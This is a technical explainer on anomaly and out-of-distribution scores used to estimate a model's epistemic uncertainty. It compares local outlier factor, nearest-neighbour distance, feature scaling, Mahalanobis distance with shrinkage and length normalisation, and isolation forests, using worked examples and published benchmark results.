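Many datasets are dense in some regions simply because those inputs are common. A hospital may have thousands of records of routine complaints and a few dozen of a rare disease, but outcomes don't necessarily vary more slowly among patients with the rare disease. If they vary equally fast in both groups, epistemic uncertainty is higher for the rare one. LOF would still give typical members of both groups a score near 1, provided the rare group has clearly more than k members.

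A user cannot tell from the inputs which case applies, because both involve the same ten points. With labels, they can check whether the error on held-out examples increases with absolute distance, with LOF or with neither.

### What happens when data are added

LOF can also rise when training points are added, which a measure of epistemic uncertainty should not do. Adding points at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 halves the spacing of the tight cluster. The second-neighbour distance of the query at 0.9 falls slightly, from 0.6 to 0.55, but its LOF rises from 3.7 to 7.0 because the density has increased around its neighbours and hardly changed around the query. Adding the same four points cannot raise the variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, whatever its length-scale.

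Inside a cluster, LOF stays near 1 whether the cluster has a hundred members or a million, whereas nearest-neighbour distance with a fixed k shrinks as the cluster gains members. LOF can therefore rank inputs against one training set, but comparing its values before and after data collection does not show how much the model has learned.

Repeated examples cause an extreme version of this problem. If more than k training points are identical, their reachability distances to each other are zero, so their density is infinite. Any distinct query that has one of them as a neighbour then has an infinite LOF. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at different locations. This removes the infinity but ignores the repeated labels, which reduce epistemic uncertainty when the outcome is noisy.

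### Scoring new inputs

Breunig and colleagues defined LOF for finding outliers within one dataset, where every point is both a candidate outlier and a possible neighbour of the others. Estimating a model's uncertainty requires scoring new inputs against a fixed training set. Muhr and colleagues call the first setting closed-world and the second open-world. They note that common software focuses on the open-world setting, although the methods' definitions cover only the closed-world one.

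The adapted algorithm computes the k-distance and density of each training point once, without counting the point as its own neighbour, and stores both. For a query, it finds the k nearest training points, computes the query's density using their stored k-distances, and compares it with their stored densities. Scoring a query takes only a few operations per neighbour beyond the neighbour search that any nearest-neighbour score needs. This procedure produced all the scores in the table above.

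The alternative is to add the query to the dataset and recompute everything. The query at 15 would then become a neighbour of 14, and its LOF would fall from 1.33 to 1.25. The change is small for a single query but can be large for a batch. If a camera fault produces fifty similar images and the user adds them all, they become each other's neighbours and can all score near 1. The model was not trained on labels for these images, so they should not lower each other's scores, and keeping the training set fixed prevents this.

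LOF scores for training points and new queries are not directly comparable, because a training point cannot be its own neighbour. A training point at 14 has an LOF of 1.25, but a new query at exactly 14 has an LOF of 1 because its nearest neighbour is that training point. LOF still needs a threshold, since typical inputs score around 1 but an ordinary input can score higher, and LOF does not determine how much higher. As with nearest-neighbour distance, it is safer to set the threshold using held-out examples.

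### Choosing k

LOF is sensitive to k in a different way from nearest-neighbour distance, because k also determines the neighbours' densities. In the example, raising k from 2 to 4 lowers the LOF of the query at 0.9 from 3.7 to 2.0, and with k = 5 it is exactly 1. Each member of the tight cluster has only four others around it, so its fifth neighbour is the point at 10, and its k-distance jumps from at most 0.4 to nearly 10. Every reachability distance in and around the cluster is then close to 10, which hides the gap between the cluster and the query. The query's plain fifth-neighbour distance is only 0.9, so the larger k affects it far less.

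Breunig and colleagues therefore treat the lower limit for k as the smallest number of points that should count as a cluster. They also recommend a k of at least 10 to reduce chance variation. With a smaller k, some points in a uniform distribution have an LOF well above 1, although none is an outlier. In their experiments, a lower limit of 10 to 20 generally worked well. The example above uses k = 2 only to keep the arithmetic short.

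The upper limit on k is the size of the largest group whose members might all be outliers. Breunig and colleagues illustrate this with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The members of the smallest group are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. From k = 36, the neighbourhoods of points in the middle group include points from the smallest group. The middle group's points become outliers only at k = 45, because each has just 44 other points in the two smaller groups and its neighbourhood must extend into the group of 500.

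LOF can rise and fall as k grows, even for points from a single normal distribution. Breunig and colleagues suggest computing it for every k in a range and keeping the maximum, since the minimum could hide an outlier. Using k from 30 to 50, they applied this method to the ice-hockey statistics that Knorr and Ng had used. On one set of three measures, the player with the highest LOF, 2.4, was also the only outlier under Knorr and Ng's rule. The two methods can agree when an outlier is far from everything else.

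### Variants

Many later methods keep the comparison with neighbours and change the density estimate.

- *Simplified LOF* drops the reachability distance and uses one divided by the k-distance as the density. In the example it gives 4.5 for the query at 0.9 and 1.5 for the query at 15, the same order as LOF.
- *LoOP* (local outlier probabilities) bases the density on the root mean square distance to the neighbours and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.
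- *COF* (connectivity-based outlier factor) links the point and its neighbours in a tree with the smallest possible total length, and uses the lengths of the links. Neighbours strung out along a line then count as close if each is near the next.

All three are relative scores, so the argument about absolute and relative density applies to them as well.

### How LOF and neighbour distance compare in practice

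*On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Campos, Zimek and colleagues, 2016) is the most extensive comparison within this family of methods. It tests 12 methods based on the k nearest neighbours, including the k-th distance, the sum of the k distances, LOF and the three variants above. The 23 datasets range from 80 to about 60,000 records and from 5 to 1,555 features. Eleven come from earlier papers on outlier detection. In the other twelve, the outliers have a practical meaning, such as forged stamps or diseased trees.

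Most of these datasets were originally meant for classification, and the class treated as outliers is often too large. In the Parkinson's disease data, for example, 147 of the 195 records are "outliers". Campos and colleagues therefore randomly reduced the outlier class to 20%, 10%, 5% or 2% of the data, and repeated the draw ten times. They also prepared versions with and without duplicates, and with and without every feature rescaled to between 0 and 1. This produced about 1,000 versions of the datasets. With k from 1 to 100, there were more than 1.3 million experiments, according to a talk on the study by Zimek (2016).

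No method or value of k was best throughout. Zimek reports that performance trends differed between methods, datasets, parameter values and measures of success. A comparison at a single k could therefore favour either LOF or plain distance, depending on the k chosen.

The main statistical test compared twelve methods on 21 of the 23 datasets, using the rescaled versions without duplicates. It gave each method the k with the highest AUROC on each dataset. LOF and the k-th distance did not differ significantly, but LOF was significantly better than four of the other methods, while the k-th distance was significantly better than one. These results weakly favour LOF. They do not establish that the two methods are equally good, because a test of this size can detect only large differences in average rank.

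Choosing the best k also requires labelled outliers, which a user who needs an anomaly score usually lacks. Both methods would therefore probably do worse in practice, and performance would drop more for the one more sensitive to k. Campos and colleagues also warn that programs differ in whether they count a point as its own neighbour and in how they treat ties and duplicates, so the same method can give slightly different results.

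The outlier labels are another weakness. In a later presentation, *On the Evaluation of Outlier Detection*, Campos, Zimek and colleagues (2016) call it a "common problematic assumption" that thinning out a class turns its members into outliers. Twenty handwritten fours among thousands of other digits are rare, but they need not lie in a sparse region. The study also looked for outliers within a dataset that already contained them, and it measured how well they were detected rather than a model's error, so it offers only indirect evidence about which score better tracks epistemic uncertainty on new inputs.

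Results also conflict when local and global anomalies are tested separately. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which LOF was best at finding local anomalies, meaning points in sparser surroundings than their neighbours, and nearest-neighbour distance was among the best at finding global ones. In the paper's own tests, however, nearest-neighbour distance came first on the datasets it classed as local, even though Breunig and colleagues designed LOF for that setting.

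## Standardising, decorrelating and normalising features

Nearest-neighbour distance and LOF both use the Euclidean distance between inputs, which depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a hospital's patients have an average body temperature of 37 °C (standard deviation 0.5 °C) and an average systolic blood pressure of 120 mmHg (standard deviation 15 mmHg). Patient A has a temperature of 41 °C and average blood pressure. Patient B has an average temperature and a blood pressure of 130 mmHg. Patient A is dangerously ill and patient B is unremarkable, but A is only 4 units from the average patient while B is 10 units away. If the hospital recorded pressure in kilopascals, B's distance would be 1.3, and A would be farther from the average than B.

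### Choosing a scale for each feature

The usual remedy is to divide each feature by a measure of its spread. Kandanaarachchi, Muñoz and colleagues (2019), in *On normalization and algorithm selection for unsupervised outlier detection*, compare four ways of doing this:

- *Min–max* scaling subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, so the training values run from 0 to 1.
- *z-scores* subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.
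- *Median–IQR* scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.
- *Median–MAD* scaling subtracts the median and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median.

The subtraction has no effect on the distance between two inputs, because it cancels. If s_j is the spread of feature j, the squared distance between x and x′ after scaling is

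Σ_j (x_j − x′_j)² / s_j².

Choosing a scaling method therefore means choosing each feature's weight, 1/s_j². With z-scores, patient A is 8 units from the average patient and patient B is 0.67 units away.

Outliers in the training data affect the four measures of spread very differently. Suppose a feature takes the values 1 to 9, once each, and someone mistypes the 9 as 900. The table shows each measure of spread, and the scaled distance between 2 and 7, before and after the error.

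| Measure of spread | Correct data | With the error | Distance from 2 to 7, correct data | Distance from 2 to 7, with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 8 | 899 | 0.63 | 0.006 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 299 | 1.83 | 0.017 |
| Interquartile range | 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Median absolute deviation | 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

With min–max scaling or z-scores, the error divides the feature's weight by more than 10,000, which practically removes the feature from the distance. In a large dataset, a single extreme value affects the standard deviation less than the range. For example, adding a value of 100 to 10,000 normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1 raises the standard deviation to 1.4 and the range from about 8 to about 104.

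The median-based measures can also fail. If more than half of the patients have never had an operation, the median absolute deviation of the number of operations is zero, and dividing by it is impossible. A deviation close to zero is nearly as bad, because it gives the feature a very large weight.

The user should compute the chosen measure from the training data and apply it unchanged to new inputs. If the hospital rescaled each day's patient data by that day's mean and standard deviation, a day when everyone had a fever would look normal.

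### How much scaling matters in practice

Kandanaarachchi and colleagues generated sets of 100 uniformly distributed points and checked whether each point kept the same nearest neighbour under all four scalings. With two features, about 5% of points changed nearest neighbour. With 20 features, 25% did, and adding a single outlier raised this to 30%. All the features had the same distribution, so without the outlier the changes came only from chance differences in the measured spreads.

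They then ran 14 detectors on about 12,200 datasets, derived from roughly 200 sources, mostly by thinning out one class of a classification dataset until it made up 2% or 5% of the data. For nearest-neighbour distance, all four scalings gave a significantly higher AUROC than no scaling. For LOF, only min–max scaling and z-scores did. Scaling made no significant difference to the isolation forest, which splits the data on one feature at a time.

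A statistical test confirmed that scaling affects detectors differently, so their ranking can depend on the scaling. Comparing detectors on unscaled data puts nearest-neighbour distance at a disadvantage against an isolation forest. On average, though, the choice of detector affected the AUROC more than the choice of scaling.

No scaling method was always best. Min–max scaling beat median–IQR scaling on 57% of the datasets for the k-th neighbour distance and on 51% for LOF. Kandanaarachchi and colleagues suggest that the better choice depends on the direction in which the outliers lie. Their example has one feature with a range of 85 and another with a range of 8. An outlier at 48 on the wider feature ranked above 96% of the ordinary points with median–IQR scaling and 93% with min–max scaling. An outlier at 4.7 on the narrower feature ranked above 77% with median–IQR scaling and 86% with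 min–max scaling. Users who don't know what the anomalies look like can't choose a scaling method on this basis.

Some of the apparent sensitivity to scaling is noise. The isolation forest's AUROC differed by more than 0.05 between its best and worst scaling on 79% of the datasets, compared with 51% for the k-th neighbour distance, even though no scaling worked better for the forest on average. Kandanaarachchi and colleagues attribute this variation to the random choice of features when the trees are built. The significance tests also warrant some caution, because thousands of variants of the same 200 sources are not independent.

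### Correlated features

Rescaling features one at a time does not remove redundancy between them. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit have identical z-scores, so including both counts temperature twice in the squared distance. Suppose the standardised features are temperature and nine body measurements that rise and fall together almost perfectly. A person with an average temperature who is two standard deviations above average on every body measurement is √(9 × 2²) = 6 units from the mean. A person of average size whose temperature is five standard deviations too high is 5 units away, so they rank as less unusual.

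Euclidean distance also misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose standardised height and weight have a correlation of 0.9. Someone at (1, 1) is one standard deviation taller and heavier than average, while someone at (1, −1) is equally tall but one standard deviation lighter than average. Both are 1.41 units from the mean, although the second combination is much rarer.

### Mahalanobis distance

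*Whitening* corrects for both scale and correlation. Let μ be the mean of the training inputs and Σ their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The eigenvectors of Σ, also called principal components, are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of the data along the eigenvector u_i.

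To whiten an input x, we first compute its coordinate along each eigenvector, y_i = u_iᵀ(x − μ), and then divide that coordinate by its standard deviation, √λ_i. The resulting coordinates have unit variance and no correlation over the training set. The squared Euclidean distance from the mean in these coordinates is

D²(x) = Σ_i y_i²/λ_i = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

and D is the Mahalanobis distance. It is thus ordinary Euclidean distance, measured after whitening.

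For height and weight, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with variance 1.9, and along (1, −1), with variance 0.1. Both people have a squared Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. The tall, heavy person has D² = 2/1.9, so D = 1.03. The tall, light person has D² = 2/0.1 = 20, so D = 4.47. If the data are normally distributed, 59% of people have a larger D than the first person, but only about one in 22,000 has a larger D than the second.

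Replacing μ with another input gives the Mahalanobis distance between two inputs, which nearest-neighbour scores and LOF can use in place of Euclidean distance. The distance to the mean takes less memory and computation because it requires no stored examples, but it treats the data as a single cluster. In the earlier example of two clusters around −5 and +5, a query at 0 is at the mean and scores zero. Detectors that use a trained classifier's features therefore often measure the distance to the nearest class mean.

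For a linear model, however, a score of zero between the clusters is the right answer. When someone fits a linear model with an intercept to n examples by least squares, the epistemic variance of its prediction at x is

σ² (1/n + D²(x)/(n − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. Mahalanobis distance therefore ranks inputs exactly as the linear model's epistemic uncertainty does, provided the model is of the right form. This is why the straight line through the two clusters is most certain in the gap. D itself does not shrink as data arrive, but the formula divides it by the number of examples. For D = 4.47, the variance is 0.21σ² with 101 examples and 0.021σ² with 1,001.

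### When whitening does harm

Dividing by λ_i gives the most weight to directions in which the training data vary least. This weighting is appropriate for an unpenalised linear model, because the slope in a direction is hard to estimate when the data vary little along it. Other models' predictions may not depend on these directions, and the score then includes differences that have no effect on the prediction.

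Suppose a weather station has two thermometers side by side. The temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C, and each thermometer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01 °C. If a new logger rounds readings to one decimal place, the two thermometers may show 20.0 and 20.1 °C. This 0.1 °C difference is about seven times its usual standard deviation, so the Mahalanobis distance is at least 7. A day 15 °C hotter than average has a distance of only 3.

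Covariance is also hard to estimate with many features. For 1,000 features, the matrix contains 500,500 separate numbers. Unless there are more examples than features, at least one estimated eigenvalue is zero, so the distance is undefined. Even with more examples, the estimated eigenvalues are too spread out. With 1,000 uncorrelated, normally distributed features of unit variance, every true eigenvalue is 1, but estimates from 2,000 examples range from about 0.09 to 2.9.

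The directions with underestimated variance then inflate the scores of new inputs. In this example, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages about 1,000 for the training inputs and about 2,000 for new inputs from the same distribution. A threshold based on the training scores would flag nearly every new input, so setting the threshold requires held-out examples.

**Shrinkage** reduces both problems by mixing the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

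Σ_α = (1 − α) Σ + α v I,

where v is the average variance of the features and α lies between 0 and 1. This raises the small eigenvalues and lowers the large ones. With α = 0.1, the distance of the tall, light person falls from 4.47 to 3.24, and with α = 1 it returns to the Euclidean value of 1.41. For the two thermometers, α = 0.01 is enough to reduce the effect of the rounding from 7 to 0.14. Shrinkage also has an interpretation in terms of uncertainty. If a linear model has a Gaussian prior that favours small coefficients, ranking inputs by its epistemic variance is the same as ranking them by a shrunken Mahalanobis distance. The stronger the prior relative to the data, the larger α is.

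**Robust covariance** estimates reduce the effect of outliers in the training set. Suppose 99 people have exactly the height and weight covariance above, and a recording error puts a hundredth person at (10, −10). That one record raises the variance along (1, −1) from 0.1 to about 2.1. The tall, light person's distance drops from 4.47 to 0.88, which is less than the tall, heavy person's 1.04. One common method, the *minimum covariance determinant*, looks for a subset of the data, often about half, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and estimates the mean and covariance from that subset. It needs many more examples than features because it uses only part of the data.

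**Dropping directions** is a third option. Users often keep the directions with the largest variance and discard the rest as noise, but an experiment on learned features suggests that this can remove most of the detection signal. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, took the 512 features of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance to the nearest class mean using different sets of principal components, with photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs.

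| Distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 components | 0.9392 |
| Mahalanobis, components 1–9 | 0.8809 |
| Mahalanobis, components 10–512 | 0.9405 |
| Euclidean | 0.8933 |

The first nine components explain about 70% of the variance, yet the other 503 detect OOD inputs just as well without them. Euclidean distance gives these small components little weight, which is consistent with its lower score. Measuring distance to the overall mean, ignoring the classes, also gave an AUROC of 0.9392.

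Kamoi and Kobayashi also trained simple classifiers on the principal components. The first nine components gave 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512. The other 503 gave 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. The score thus detects unfamiliar images mainly through directions that contribute little to the classification. A high score can correctly indicate that an image is unfamiliar but be a poor sign that the prediction is wrong.

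### Which transformations change which scores

Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear map A of the features, because the covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and A cancels from the formula for the squared distance D². Standardising the features first therefore has no effect on the distance unless the user also applies shrinkage, which depends on the scale of each feature.

The table below shows how applying the same transformation to the training data and the query affects the scores when every mean, covariance and tree is then recomputed. "Same order" means the scores change but their ranking does not.

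| Transformation | Nearest-neighbour distance | Nearest-neighbour distance after z-scores | LOF | Mahalanobis distance | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to a feature | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Multiplying all features by the same constant | Same order | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Multiplying one feature by a constant | Changes | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
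| Rotating the data | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| Any invertible linear map | Changes | Changes | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |
| Taking the logarithm of a feature | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Length normalisation | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

For the isolation forest, "unchanged" means unchanged on average over random forests, since two forests grown on the same data differ slightly. Its trees choose split points at random between a feature's lowest and highest values, so multiplying the feature by a constant scales the split points along with the data. A rotation mixes the features, and a logarithm changes the relative sizes of the gaps between values, so either can change the scores.

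Taking logarithms affects all of the scores. Suppose the training incomes are 100,000 and 1,000,000 and a query has an income of 500,000. The nearest training income is 100,000 in the original units, but 1,000,000 after taking logarithms. The logarithm is the better choice if equal percentage changes in income affect the outcome equally, but this cannot be determined from the inputs alone.

### Weighting features by their importance to the model

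Standardisation gives all features the same weight, including those unrelated to the outcome. The Gaussian process for the robot arm avoided this by learning a separate length-scale for each input. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose a similar correction that works with other models. They developed it for environmental maps, where a model trained on measurements at some sites predicts, for example, soil properties across a region.

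Their method converts each feature to z-scores and multiplies it by its importance w_j in the trained model. Many machine-learning methods supply such an estimate, for example from the loss of accuracy when someone shuffles the feature's values. The *dissimilarity index* of a query is then

DI = (weighted distance to the nearest training point) / (mean weighted distance between pairs of training points).

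The index is zero for an exact copy of a training input and exceeds 1 when the distance to the nearest training point is greater than the average distance between pairs of training points. If two features have importances of 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of one standard deviation in the first counts for more than a difference of five standard deviations in the second.

Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold using cross-validation, which splits the training data into several folds and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. For every training point, they compute the index using the nearest point in a different fold. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. Inputs below the threshold form the model's *area of applicability*.

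In a test of the method on simulated data, where the true outcome is known everywhere, the prediction error inside the area of applicability was comparable to the cross-validation error. Outside that area, the cross-validation error no longer applied. This is direct evidence that distance can be used to identify where a model's measured accuracy stops holding, although simulated data may be an easier test than real environments.

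The weights can also understate distance. A model trained only on lowland sites may assign almost no importance to altitude, because altitude hardly varied in its training data. If that importance is 0.01, a mountain site 100 standard deviations above the training altitudes counts as only one unit away, the same as a difference of one standard deviation in a feature with an importance of 1. If two identical features each receive half of the importance, together they contribute half as much to the squared distance as a single feature with all of it would.

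The index still depends on how the user expresses each feature. Taking the logarithm of a feature leaves a random forest almost unchanged, because its trees depend on the order of the feature's values, but it changes the distances. Two nearly identical models can therefore receive different uncertainty estimates for the same input. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that computes the index with optional importance weights.

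### Length normalisation

Learned feature vectors also vary in length. Length normalisation divides each vector by its length, so that all vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1 and differ only in direction. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 units apart before normalisation and identical afterwards. If θ is the angle between two vectors, the squared distance between them after normalisation is 2 − 2 cos θ, so ranking neighbours by distance is the same as ranking them by angle.

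In a typical classifier, the direction of a feature vector matters more than its length because the last layer scores each class by the inner product of the vector with that class's weights. Ignoring constant offsets, doubling the vector's length doubles every class score and leaves the predicted class the same.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compared nearest-neighbour distance with and without length normalisation. They measured FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when its threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate, and report that normalisation improved it by 61.05%. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), which describes the same experiments, reports that using the mean of the k distances instead of the k-th made little difference.

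Length normalisation can still be necessary even with whitening. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) investigated why Mahalanobis distance works well with some image classifiers and badly with others that are just as accurate. The standard method models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. In high dimensions, this implies that feature vectors from the same class have nearly equal lengths. In the SwinV2-B network, the lengths varied far more than this, both within and between classes.

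A shared covariance matrix fits poorly when some classes are more spread out than others. Suppose two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 along some direction. Their shared variance is 5, so the shared standard deviation is 2.24. An input 3 units from the mean of the tight class is three of that class's standard deviations away but scores only 1.34. An ordinary member of the loose class, 4.5 units from its mean, is only 1.5 of its class's standard deviations away but scores 2.01.

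Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, longer feature vectors received higher scores, whether or not the input was OOD. This explains some failures on synthetic images. A plain black image has little variation and often produces small activations, so its feature vector is short and the detector scores it as in-distribution.

Their method, Mahalanobis++, normalises the length of every training and test vector before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. It requires no retraining. They tested it on 44 publicly available classifiers for ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using five sets of OOD images. One of these sets, NINCO, has been cleaned of images that belong to ImageNet classes. They also tested eight networks trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

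| Networks and OOD images | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| 44 ImageNet models, mean over five OOD sets | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| 44 ImageNet models, NINCO only | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| SwinV2-B, NINCO only | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ViT-B16 trained with "augreg", NINCO only | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| Eight CIFAR-100 networks, mean over OOD sets | 52.5% | 44.1% |

Normalisation lowered the average miss rate for 41 of the 44 ImageNet models. One network's miss rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, which accounts for a noticeable part of the mean improvement, but without that network the improvement would still be about 6.6 percentage points. Nearest-neighbour distance on length-normalised features had a mean miss rate of 48.9%, so whitening and class means helped as well.

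Two of the three models that did not improve are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a particular combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths were already close to what the Gaussian model predicts, which supports Müller and Hein's explanation. A test on 17 kinds of synthetic image also supports it. With a SwinV2 network, the detector failed on 10 kinds before normalisation, missing at least 10% of the images in each, and on none afterwards.

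Normalisation also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. At a 5% false-alarm rate on SwinV2-B, the detector wrongly flagged ImageNet test images from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after. With normalisation, the detector still missed about a third of OOD images on average, and 43% on the cleaned NINCO set.

Length normalisation does not remove extreme values in individual features. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) clip stored training features that lie too far from their mean, with the limit set at a percentile of the training deviations, and leave the query's features unchanged. With a network trained on ImageNet, this reduced the miss rate of nearest-neighbour distance on near-OOD images by 5.65%, while performance on far-OOD images stayed the same or improved slightly. Some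 of the clipped training features had been closer to near-OOD images than to ordinary ones.

For raw measurements, length normalisation is usually a mistake, because a vector's length contains much of the information. After conversion to z-scores, a patient at (1, 1) is ordinary, while one at (100, 100) is an extreme anomaly or a recording error. Dividing by length moves both to (0.71, 0.71), so every distance score is then the same for both.

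## Isolation forests and how they compare with neighbour-based scores

An isolation forest is a set of random trees that scores an input by how few random splits separate it from the training data. Each split compares a single feature with a threshold, so the user doesn't have to choose a metric or put the features on a common scale. An anomaly usually takes fewer splits to separate than an ordinary input, because it has few similar examples around it or an extreme value on some feature.

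Isolation forests date from 2008. *Isolation-based anomaly detection* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2012) describes them as fundamentally different from earlier detectors because they use no distance or density measure.

### How a forest scores an input

The algorithm builds each tree as follows.

1. Draw ψ training inputs at random. A common choice is 256.
2. Pick a feature at random.
3. Pick a split value at random, uniformly between the lowest and highest values of that feature among the inputs drawn.
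4. Send inputs below the split value to the left branch and the others to the right branch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 within each branch, using only the inputs in that branch, until a branch holds a single input or the tree reaches its height limit.

The height limit is log₂ψ, rounded up, or 8 for 256 inputs. To score a query x, the algorithm sends it down the tree and counts the splits on its way to a final branch, or *leaf*. This count is the path length h(x). If the leaf still holds m training inputs because the tree reached its height limit, the algorithm adds c(m), an estimate of how many more splits it would have needed. It then averages the path length over all trees, typically 100, and converts the average E[h(x)] into a score:

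s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(ψ)).

Marteau, Soheily-Khah and Béchet (2017), in *Hybrid Isolation Forest*, reproduce the original formula for c:

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i.

Here c(n) is the average path length in a random binary search tree with n leaves. It grows roughly as the logarithm of n, from 10.2 for 256 inputs to 26.8 for a million, although the longest possible path has n − 1 splits. Dividing an input's average path length by c(ψ), where ψ is the sample size for each tree, makes scores from forests with different sample sizes more comparable. An input whose average path length equals c(ψ) scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the path gets shorter. Within one forest c(ψ) is constant, so the ranking of inputs, and hence the AUROC, depends only on the average path length.

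### Speed and subsampling

With the usual settings, a query takes at most eight comparisons in each of 100 trees, or 800 in total, regardless of the number of training examples or features. Brute-force neighbour search took a billion subtractions in the earlier example. A forest also stores at most 255 splits per tree, and the training data isn't needed once the trees are built.

Liu and colleagues argue that small samples also improve detection. In a large dataset, ordinary inputs close to an anomaly increase the number of splits needed to separate it, which is called *swamping*. Anomalies that form a group also make each other harder to detect, which is called *masking*. Sampling reduces masking, as it does with neighbour distance, because a small sample of a large dataset rarely contains more than one member of a small group.

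Isolation forests use random trees, so an input's score varies somewhat from one forest to another. For 256 evenly spaced values of a single feature and 100 fully grown trees, the score of a central value has a standard deviation of about 0.01 across forests. This variation can change the order of inputs whose scores are close.

### Expected path length with one feature

Although the trees are random, the average path length has an exact formula when there is only one feature. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, derived an analytical expression for the score in the limit of infinitely many trees. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, give a simple closed form for fully grown trees. If the training values in increasing order are x₁, …, xₙ, the expected path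 length of xᵢ is

Σ_{j=2}^{i} (x_j − x_{j−1})/(x_i − x_{j−1}) + Σ_{j=i+1}^{n} (x_j − x_{j−1})/(x_j − x_i).

The first sum covers the gaps to the left of xᵢ and the second covers those to its right. Each term is the probability that a split in that gap lies on the path to xᵢ. This happens if the gap is split before every gap between it and xᵢ, and wider gaps are more likely to be split first because split values are uniformly distributed.

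For the training values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 used earlier, the terms for the value 10 are 1/10, 1/9, 1/8 and 7/7, which add up to an expected path length of 1.34. In 70% of trees, the first split falls between 3 and 10 and so isolates 10 immediately. The expected path lengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 2.53, 3.28, 3.38 and 2.83. These are all longer, so the forest correctly ranks 10 as the most anomalous training value.

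Zheng and colleagues show that the expected path length of a new query between two training values is a linear interpolation of the expected path lengths of those two values. The table gives the results for several inputs, with c(5) = 2.57.

| Input | Expected path length | Forest score | Distance to nearest training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 2.53 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| −1 | 2.53 | 0.50 | 1 |
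| 2 | 3.38 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 6.5 | 2.08 | 0.57 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 11 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 990 |

The forest gives 10 a higher anomaly score than 6.5, although 10 is a training example and 6.5 is in the middle of an empty gap. This order is sensible for finding odd records in the dataset. But it is wrong for estimating epistemic uncertainty whenever the label at 10 is reliable, because the model has learned the outcome at 10 and has no training examples near 6.5. Nearest-neighbour distance correctly gives 6.5 the higher score.

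The formula is not exact for more than one feature. Zheng and colleagues calculate the expected path lengths for four points almost on a line in two dimensions. For one of them, the true value is 491/288, while averaging the one-feature results gives 492/288. The difference is tiny here, but they suspect no general closed form exists, because each split changes which features and values are available for the next.

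### Queries outside the range of the data

In the table, the queries at 11 and 1,000 have the same score as the training value 10. This follows from the third step of the algorithm. Every split value lies between the lowest and highest training values in its branch, so a query above the highest training value always goes the same way as that value and ends in the same leaf. With any number of features, moving each of a query's out-of-range values to the nearest end of that feature's training range leaves the score unchanged.

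A score can level off and still be a reasonable measure of epistemic uncertainty. A Gaussian process's variance, for example, levels off at its maximum. The forest's score instead levels off at whatever value it has at the edge of the training data. In the example, a query at −1,000 scores 0.504, barely above the 0.5 of an input with an average path length. No threshold can flag this query without also flagging the training value 0.

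The problem is smaller when training examples become rare towards the edge. Even with 256 evenly spaced values, the lowest and highest score 0.66 and the central ones 0.48. Every query outside the range then scores 0.66, so a threshold of 0.6 would flag it, along with some ordinary inputs near the edges.

An isolation forest fails to detect an out-of-range value when many training examples lie at that end of the feature's range. Suppose one feature is daily rainfall, and most days in the training data are dry. If a broken gauge reports −999 mm, the forest gives that day the same score as a dry day with the same values on the other features. A user can catch these errors by checking whether each feature lies within its training range.

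Neighbour distance grows without limit as a query moves away from the data, so it can distinguish a query slightly beyond the training range from one a hundred times farther away. An isolation forest can show that a query is near or beyond the edge of the data, but not how far beyond. This difference matters most when a model has to extrapolate.

The limit applies only to inputs absent from the training set. If 1,000 were a sixth training value, it would widen the range of possible splits, and its expected path length would be 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. Tests that include the anomalies in the training data, as many outlier benchmarks do, therefore do not reveal this weakness.

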